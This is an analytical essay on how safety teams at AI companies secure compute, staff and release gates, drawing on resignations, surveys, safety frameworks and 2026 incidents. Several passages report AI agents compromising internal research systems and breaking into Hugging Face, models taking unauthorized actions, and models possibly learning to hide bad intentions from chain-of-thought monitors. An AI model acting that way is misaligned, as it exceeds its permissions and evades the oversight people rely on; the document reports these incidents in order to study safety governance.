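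Another argument for frequent releases is that companies learn things from real use that they can't learn from tests. Former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage addressed this argument after David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, resigned in protest at its safety culture. Brundage agreed that companies should learn this way, but objected to releasing models with known flaws, because this often speeds up releases without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that gradual release had been a massive success, and that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, companies will have learned this from releasing them gradually. Mowshowitz quotes both. The sycophantic update gives each of them some support, because real use exposed the problem within days, but some testers had already sensed it.

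### Work that takes calendar time

More chips do little to speed up expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model do something dangerous. A biologist or hacker has to learn how the model behaves, try an approach and think of a better one. After six days with o1-preview, METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because small changes to the scaffold (the software that lets a model work as an agent) had improved the results a lot and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

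Fixing a flaw in a new model also takes time, because staff have to find the cause, retrain the model and check that they haven't created another problem. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but that was because it still had a version that worked.

Each repair also produces a new version, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Suppose testing takes five days, repairs take four, and repeating the tests takes another five. A company with 14 days can test the version it releases. A company with only seven would have two days left after the first round of tests, and would have to release the model with a known flaw, rush out an untested repair, or miss the launch date. The practical objection to testing checkpoints is that even if the final version is nearly identical, the small difference may be an untested repair.

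The number of days is a poor measure of testing without knowing how many people worked on it and what they covered. Forty people working for 5 days put in 200 person-days, as do four people working for 50 days. The larger team can cover more subjects, while the smaller one has more time to follow up on what it finds. Neither is likely to find a problem outside the areas it was asked to examine.

Testers also need the right access. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo agreed in November 2026 to send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They would spend roughly 500 person-days investigating whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this.

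In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was limiting the assessment to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen of OpenAI replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial offer, which Chen said included OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff. He added that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the access insufficient and expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

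## Surveys, interviews and public statements from people who do safety work

Much of the evidence about rushed testing at OpenAI comes from a handful of current and former employees, most of them anonymous. Academic researchers have questioned larger groups, but mostly people who work on bias, privacy and fairness rather than on keeping very capable models under control. These researchers keep finding that the people responsible for preventing harm can't stop a product, that managers reward launches, and that objecting can damage a career.

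### Studies of technology workers

Large technology companies began putting people in charge of ethics in the 2010s. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed some of these "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley and found that their work conflicted with the industry's older beliefs that talented people would work out the right answer, that technology would solve most problems, and that market demand should determine what to build. The researchers saw a danger that ethics work would be reshaped to fit these beliefs. A company might, for instance, readily adopt software that measures bias but refuse to drop a profitable product.

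Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations about what helped or hindered their work. Most commonly, companies acted only when news coverage or regulators pushed them to, and work was left undone because nobody knew whose job it was. Some companies had begun to look for problems before anyone complained.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), the study closest to the question of unused fixes, draws on interviews with 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. They had little formal authority, so they had to rely on influence and charisma. They struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches, and they couldn't easily express their results in the metrics that managers used. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they depended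 on. Anyone who raised a problem did so largely alone and at personal risk, which was often greater for people from marginalized backgrounds.

AI companies have continued to reorganize. OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models, in August 2026, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. OpenAI said other teams had taken over the work. The change may be an improvement if those teams can install safeguards themselves, but the study by Ali and colleagues is a reason to check whether the staff involved still know whom to contact.

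Software engineers usually have more bargaining power than ethics staff because companies need them to build the product. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2023), a study based on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews, found that many engineers still can't resolve their own ethical concerns because of obstacles such as insecure jobs and their employers' incentives. The researchers concluded that teaching engineers to recognize ethical problems wasn't enough, because many already recognized them but lacked the power to act.

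For *Power and Play* (2024), researchers had three corporate teams and one team of activists play a game that prompted discussion of AI ethics, then asked them about their past discussions at work. Whether people felt free to criticize depended on who held power in the group and on what they thought was within the project's scope. So if a meeting is supposed to be about something else, an engineer may not mention a risk that everyone in the room can see.

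*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners and confirmed that many lacked the support to deal with ethical problems. Marginalized staff in the survey reported concerns more often than others and also felt more able to act on them. This complicates the earlier finding about marginalized staff but is compatible with it, because a person can feel able to speak up and still suffer for it.

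All these studies used volunteers, who may be unhappier than their colleagues, so the results can't show how common the problems are. Employees in most departments would probably also say they need more authority. Asking a company's lawyers and security staff the same questions would help, because a safety team's complaint means more if those groups can stop a launch and the safety team can't.

The studies also predate AI companies' safety frameworks and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which shows that safety results can stop a major launch. But in June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, and no firm rule required them to stop the test. The studies' finding about missing authority seems to hold better for work inside the company than for public releases.

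### What AI researchers say about safety's priority

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of a much larger group, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. They contacted people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15 percent. They asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, compared with how much it did at the time. They defined this as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. About 70 percent answered "more" or "much more", up from 49 percent in a similar survey in 2016.

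Most of these researchers don't work on safety, so they have less to gain from that answer than the safety specialists who usually give advice on funding. But the low response rate makes the 70 percent figure uncertain. If only 40 percent of those who didn't reply wanted safety to get more priority, the share among everyone contacted would be 44.5 percent.

The question was also about society, not companies, so a respondent could want governments and universities to do more while thinking that OpenAI spends enough. And "more" doesn't specify an amount, so the survey supports the claim that investment falls short of what experts advise, but it doesn't measure the shortfall.

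Small changes in wording can greatly change the results of such surveys. An earlier survey, from 2022, asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 5 percent, but it was 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Extinction from one AI-related cause can't be more likely than extinction from all of them together, so the phrasing or the mix of people who answered must have affected the results.

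Many AI researchers also know little about safety research. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Most of them are therefore poorly placed to judge which safety techniques companies should use.

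Employees of the leading companies are better placed, and many of them have taken a public position. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had roughly 11,000 employees in March, so the signers would have made up about 12 percent of the staff even if all of them had worked at those four companies. The letter doesn't show what the rest thought, since some may have disagreed and others may have been afraid to sign.

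### David Robinson on OpenAI

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its safety framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most capable models. On October 3, 2026, shortly after resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. In an NPR interview, published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots. But he thought agents, which act in the world, needed much more rigor and redundancy than OpenAI had, even compared with a few months before. His model was a commercial airport, where a tired mechanic can check the wrong box without causing a crash because other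 safeguards catch the mistake.

Robinson's essay also complained that OpenAI lacks safety specialists from aviation and nuclear power, according to Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI* (2026). He described his former colleagues as smart and hardworking, but he wanted people who had spent their careers in industries that plan for failure. OpenAI could answer this criticism fairly easily by publishing how many such people it employs and what authority they have.

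Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that the departing OpenAI leader considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were so busy with their current projects that they had very little time for anything larger. This closely resembles the capability trap, which few other people who have worked on an AI company's safety team have described.

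OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it "can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It said it was also strengthening the security of its test environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. OpenAI had good evidence for part of this, since it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared and paused some training that summer.

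The reply is weaker on Robinson's main point. OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is the pattern he described. Holding back a model that fails a test also works only if someone has thought of the right test. Robinson's job gave him a close view of how OpenAI evaluated and described its models before release, but he probably knew less about how it divided its compute or secured its research systems. His opinion therefore carries more weight on launches than on those subjects.

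### Jacob Coxon on OpenAI and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, had spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had moved to safety research only a week before he left, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, so he can say little from experience about a safety team's budget. But he knew the people who make models more capable, and a safety team needs the chips and engineers those people use.

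He thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

These two diagnoses call for different remedies. Better information and different leaders might help if staff don't take the danger seriously, but if they take it seriously and race anyway, more information won't help much, and a larger safety budget might not either. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the second situation, because its teams cut their precautions even though they know exactly how much a disaster would harm them. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon proposed coordination between companies, possibly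 including "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future, and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies train on and would lose business if they slowed down, but Huang could still be right about the risk.

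### Mrinank Sharma on values

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team and was the first author of its 2025 paper on classifiers against jailbreaks, resigned in February 2026. In his resignation letter, he wrote that he had often found it difficult to "let our values govern our actions", according to Future Humanism. He said he had seen this in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (Intelligibberish, *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us*, 2026).

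Journalists and critics have often cited the letter as evidence against Anthropic, but Sharma doesn't specify in it which decisions he had in mind. He may have meant that product work had crowded out safety research, or something much more personal. He planned to study poetry, and his letter was also about several simultaneous world crises. Anthropic had used his team's research on classifiers, so the letter is poor evidence that the company ignores its safety researchers' results.

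Of the three who resigned, only Robinson clearly complained about a lack of resources, which were time and certain kinds of specialists. Coxon wrote about culture and the race between companies, and Sharma wrote about values. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, complained about a shortage of compute when he resigned in 2024. Companies may have given safety teams more compute since then, or people writing for the public may leave out disputes over chips because few readers would care about them.

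### Those who stayed

Some OpenAI staff, such as Johannes Heidecke and the employee known as roon, have defended the company's pace of testing and release. Heidecke has since left, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more capable models usually follow users' intentions better.

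Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly supported Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors its AI agents, put the risk of extinction at 70 percent unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

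Hubinger and Marks spoke against their employer's commercial interest weeks before its planned share sale. This makes them more credible than an official spokesperson on the state of alignment research, although their estimates of the chance of extinction are still guesses. Their statements also count somewhat in Anthropic's favor, since the company evidently lets senior staff say such things in public. Neither complained that Anthropic gave his team too little money or compute.

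Researchers can have good reasons to stay at a company they think is too careless. Safety staff can study the most capable models there, and they may believe that someone less careful would replace them. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Some staff also have shares that they would lose by leaving early. Whether safety staff stay or leave therefore doesn't prove how well a company supports safety.

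Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that spring, thought people were "individually giving up". The departures were a serious loss of experience, but the others' reasons for staying are just as relevant as the reasons people left.

### How resignations distort the picture

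Survey and interview results can depend heavily on whether current or former staff are asked. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, of whom 30 think that safety is badly neglected. Over a year, 12 of those 30 leave, along with 7 of the other 70. A reporter who interviewed all 19 leavers would find that 63 percent thought safety was badly neglected, compared with 30 percent of the original 100. In a survey of the 81 who stayed, only 22 percent would say so, and the company could report an improvement without having changed anything.

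The public usually hears an even more skewed sample, because someone who leaves for a better salary rarely writes an essay about it. Publicity skews the sample further. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and they helped spread his message. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention. Critics allege that some of these resignations are part of a coordinated campaign for regulation, but the people who resigned deny this. A claim that an advocacy group helps publicize can still be true, but such groups are more likely to promote alarming accounts than reassuring ones.

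Money can make people more or less willing to speak out. After Robinson's essay, some commenters demanded that everyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold, according to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026). Someone who is already rich can afford to speak out, and might use that freedom to be honest or just to be dramatic. Coxon gave up money by leaving two months before his shares were due to vest. People who stay have a stronger financial reason to keep quiet, particularly when their company is about to sell shares to the public.

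Confidentiality rules also limit what people can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize it in order to keep shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after it became public. The silence of people who left before then is therefore very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

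Former employees still can't reveal trade secrets, so they tend to describe a culture or a mood rather than budgets or internal memos, which would be more useful. Coxon says he isn't a whistleblower because he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for what it called mishandling of sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who was its chief futurist until July, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he argued that OpenAI needed to say what kind of information was involved, because that would determine whether such a severe step was justified. Outsiders can't tell whether the company was protecting its secrets or punishing critics. Either way, the remaining staff have more reason to be careful about what they say.

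Companies also choose who speaks for them. When NPR asked OpenAI about Robinson's criticism, a spokesperson replied rather than one of the researchers who had worked with him. Such a reply can show what the company's policy is, but not whether the staff who carry it out have enough time or authority.

Testimony is most useful for learning how people made a decision, including who objected, what reason they were given, and whether they felt able to press the objection. It is much less useful for measuring budgets or counting the safeguards a company leaves unused. Testimony is stronger when a record from the time supports it, as with the messages in which two OpenAI employees warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. It is also stronger when people with different interests agree, as when Coxon and Amodei both say that competition pushes companies to be less careful.

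An independent survey of everyone who does safety work at the leading companies would avoid much of this bias. It could guarantee anonymity, include people who left recently and report the response rate for each company. Its questions should also cover specific events, such as whether a lack of compute had delayed a respondent's experiment in the past six months, or whether a product had launched over the respondent's written objection. Answers to such questions depend less on mood, and the company could check the totals against its own records.

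## How safety teams have tried to secure budgets and authority

Safety teams at AI companies depend on executives for compute, staff and the power to delay a launch. They have tried to secure these by getting the company to reserve a budget in advance and adopt release gates, by asking for staff and compute after an incident, and by persuasion.

A company's safety commitments can fail if nobody can enforce them. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, and he gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands. His top demand was to keep a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that came close to building AI as capable as people. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, which in his view betrayed most of the charter.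 Altman doesn't remember the argument that followed. This account comes from a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. The article relies partly on notes by Amodei, who now runs a competitor to OpenAI.

| Approach | What the company promised | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved budget | OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of the compute it had secured by then | OpenAI's executives | The team got far less and lasted ten months |
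| Release gate | To hold models back until safeguards are ready | Mainly each company's own leaders | OpenAI slowed a model in August 2026; Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone |
| Moving resources after incidents | Usually nothing in advance | Executives | Training pauses of a few weeks, and large transfers of staff at Anthropic |
| Persuasion | Nothing | Nobody | Companies adopted methods that also helped their products |

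### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, led the team. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

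The wording was vague. "Secured" could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also those it had ordered. The company never told the team how it would spread the compute over the four years. The announcement was also inconsistent about who would get it. OpenAI first promised the compute right after introducing the new team, but later promised it to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute.

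The words "to date" mattered most, because they fixed the amount while OpenAI kept growing. Suppose a company makes the same pledge in a year when it uses 100 units of compute, and its use then doubles every year. The pledge could mean 20 units in each year or 20 units in total. The company could spread a total of 20 evenly, or provide 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. Safety's share of each year's compute would then be:

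| Year | Total compute | 20 units every year | 20 in total, spread evenly | 20 in total, mostly at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Over the four years, safety would get 80 units, or 5.3 percent of all compute, on the most generous reading, and 20 units, or 1.3 percent, on the other two. The company could say it had kept its promise on any of the three readings. If it had promised a fifth of the compute it used each year, safety would have received 300 units.

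OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never got close to that amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request "flex" compute for new projects between reviews, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

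Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent. If they meant a share of OpenAI's total compute, and the total had doubled since the pledge, the team was getting 2 to 4 percent of the July 2023 amount, far short of the pledged 20 percent. A team would get roughly that much at first if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, but the team didn't last that long. Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

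Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever, the chief scientist, had enough influence to argue successfully for the team's compute. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and stopped working at OpenAI after Altman returned. Five sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after that. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would mean that even Sutskever's support hadn't been enough.

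In 2024, OpenAI told US senators that it had never promised the compute to one team, that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company over several years, and that it was still keeping it. Altman described the pledge similarly that summer, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. The announcement's line about many teams partly supports this account. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to spend less on distant dangers. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about future ones. Chips were also scarce, and the refusals are weaker evidence against OpenAI if it refused other teams just as often, which Kahn's sources didn't address.

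But if any safety work counts, it's hard to see how OpenAI could break the pledge. OpenAI's monitors now use 20 percent as much compute as the systems they monitor. At that rate, monitoring an eighth of the invented company's compute in its fourth year would use up all 20 units. OpenAI could therefore meet its target by July 2027 without doing any of the research it created the team to do.

For a safety team to hold a company to a compute pledge, the pledge would need to state a share of current compute, list the work that counts, and commit the company to publishing the result every quarter. Anthropic made a start on reporting when it published a figure of 6 percent for one week in July 2026, but it hasn't promised to keep the share at any particular level.

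### How a release gate gives a safety team leverage

A release gate can help even a safety team with no budget of its own. Executives agree that a certain test result requires certain safeguards before they know which product the agreement would delay. After the test, they can argue only about the result. Without a gate, the team has to convince them that a new model is dangerous, and then that the danger justifies a delay.

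A gate also changes other teams' incentives. Suppose a model would earn $5 million a day but can't go on sale until a classifier works. Lending the safety team 20 engineers for a month might cost $1 million. If they help finish the classifier ten days sooner, the company gains $50 million. A product manager who would never have paid for the classifier as a research project then has a good reason to lend staff to it.

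OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing a model's development if the model reached the "Critical" level, so that staff could work out further safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 7, 2026, after testing its Astra model, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. This wording helped the safety staff because they didn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems before its other research, a priority that is usually hard to win in a budget meeting.

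OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks later. A critic could say that OpenAI paused only part of development when the framework called for a pause. OpenAI could answer that it acted on a suspicion and meant the pause to last only until the safeguards were ready. The company had also tightened its controls when its models approached the top danger level for biology, and Anthropic had done much the same, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

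Companies can still weaken their own safety gates. In most cases, the company writes the rule, runs the test, interprets the result and can amend the rule later. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). The safety team's leverage therefore depends partly on the safeguards of the least careful company in the industry. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework to cover training as well as release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That change could close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

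### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of danger, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and the company promised not to train or release models that its safeguards could not handle. It also promised to define the fourth level, along with early-warning tests for it, by the time its models reached the third.

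In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards but without having set out the detailed fourth-level tests it had promised in 2023, as Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that the current version did define the abilities that would put a model at the fourth level. It had published the change in a marked-up document, but its main list of revisions didn't mention that it had dropped the promise. An employee who cited the promise in a meeting might not have known that it no longer applied.

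In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had specifically mentioned that other developers might not make similar commitments. The employee who led the rewrite had pushed for it for about a year and felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The employee also conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to stop.

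A rule can distort safety work if the company doesn't intend to follow it. If a test result just above the threshold would stop a project worth billions of dollars, staff will be under pressure to find that the result is just below it, and may spend months arguing for that instead of reducing the risk. Anthropic replaced the commitment with a published plan of safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and more outside review, which gives staff less reason to argue over a single test result.

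The drawback is that the new policy also gives safety teams less to cite when they want the company to stop. Under the old policy, a safety researcher could say that a model had crossed a fixed threshold and that the company had to stop. Now the same researcher has to persuade executives that the overall risks are too high, an argument the threshold was supposed to settle in advance. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME he was worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

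Kaplan's reasoning depends largely on whether one company's pause would make the world safer. It is a version of the argument that a careful company must stay at the frontier, so it is weak if other companies would have copied the promise to pause. Critics can reply that such a promise is useful mainly when stopping is expensive, and that a company that withdraws it at that point will struggle to get anyone to trust its next one. Anthropic could have avoided some of this criticism by promising from the start to pause only if its main competitors did too.

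Anthropic has slowed down more than once since it dropped the commitment, which counts in Kaplan's favor. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training after its own hacking incidents. But management decided on each pause, and the policy didn't let safety staff demand one. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out.

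Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic now want outsiders to enforce safety requirements. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes turning voluntary frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Anthropic's Amodei wants regulators to be able to block both the training and release of models.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026

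Safety work gained people and compute much faster after the hacking incidents of summer 2026 than it had through ordinary requests. OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on on July 20, after finding that its agents had compromised its research systems, and brought it back with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety, Fortune reported. In mid-August, it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models were aligned.

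Altman gave a reason beyond the break-in when he told Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down", as Mowshowitz quotes him. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone. The safety staff's evidence about the models may therefore have mattered as much as the publicity, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the slowdown as its own idea.

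According to press summaries, OpenAI moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute toward safety, but its August 18 statement gives no such figure. Even 5 percent would be much more than the 1 to 2 percent that Superalignment reportedly received. However, much of it may have gone to running monitors. At OpenAI's estimated overhead, monitoring a quarter of its compute would use that full 5 percent, leaving nothing extra for research.

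Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause.

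About 150 of Anthropic's product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and the product teams stopped building new features. The transfers began in April, about three months before Anthropic disclosed its incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). They therefore can't have been a response to the bad publicity, though Anthropic may already have had other reasons to worry about security.

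Anthropic also required each team of transferred staff to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Borrowed staff often go back as soon as their managers need them for a launch, and this rule makes that harder. It also means Anthropic always intended the extra help to be temporary.

Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November. Mathur reports that the company was then moving more than 100 people to safety work, including some of its senior technical team leaders. Senior people can help a safety team because they know how to get things done in other teams, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had struggled after it lost Sutskever.

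Six weeks is a substantial delay at the current pace. Amodei pointed out that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up half its lead. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks of progress in late 2026 therefore equaled about three months in 2025.

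Scripps News reports that Amodei called the delays costly. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and AI stocks were moving sharply for many reasons. Still, safety staff can cite the rise when someone says that shareholders would never accept a delay.

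Some of the changes could outlast the delay. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Before adopting a major new training method, it now also assesses how the method would affect safety and how easily staff could monitor the resulting model. This acts as a small release gate inside the research process, where a safety team can ask for changes much more cheaply than after the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

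Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Serious controls to prevent incidents still seemed to him to be missing. Each pause so far has lasted as long as one company's executives wanted. OpenAI moved most of the chips it took from Astra to its other models, and while OpenAI was slowing down in August, Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

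### Persuading colleagues and executives

Safety researchers have had some of their greatest successes with methods that companies wanted for other reasons. Pachocki cites training models on human feedback, which came from alignment research and was key to the early AI assistants. Once it was clear that this improved the product, nobody had to reserve a budget for it. But this approach works only for safeguards that make or save money.

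A less obvious example is OpenAI's decision to hide its models' full written reasoning from users, as it did when it released o1-preview in 2024. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect chain-of-thought monitoring. If users could see the reasoning, the company would be under pressure to train the model to reason in ways that look acceptable, and the model might then learn to hide bad intentions. A secondary purpose was to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another company's outputs. So the design the safety researchers wanted also protected OpenAI's trade secrets, and they didn't have to ask the company to give up revenue for it.

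Researchers can also cut a safeguard's running costs until they are no longer an objection, as Anthropic's researchers did by reducing the compute their classifiers needed. Anyone who wants to leave the safeguard out then has to justify that choice. Lower costs don't address objections about delays or wrongly refused requests.

A newer argument is that capability work will stall without safety work. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress in general. If executives accept this, safety teams can request compute for monitoring research as a way to get the next model trained, which is much easier to justify in terms of return on investment. But confidence in monitoring is a bottleneck only if the company won't train a model that it can't monitor.

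Putting safety staff inside product teams is another way to gain influence. OpenAI had moved in this direction by April 2025, when it said its work on catastrophic risks was spread across teams responsible for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. But embedded staff may answer to a manager whose main job is to ship the product, and there is little public evidence on how often they get their way.

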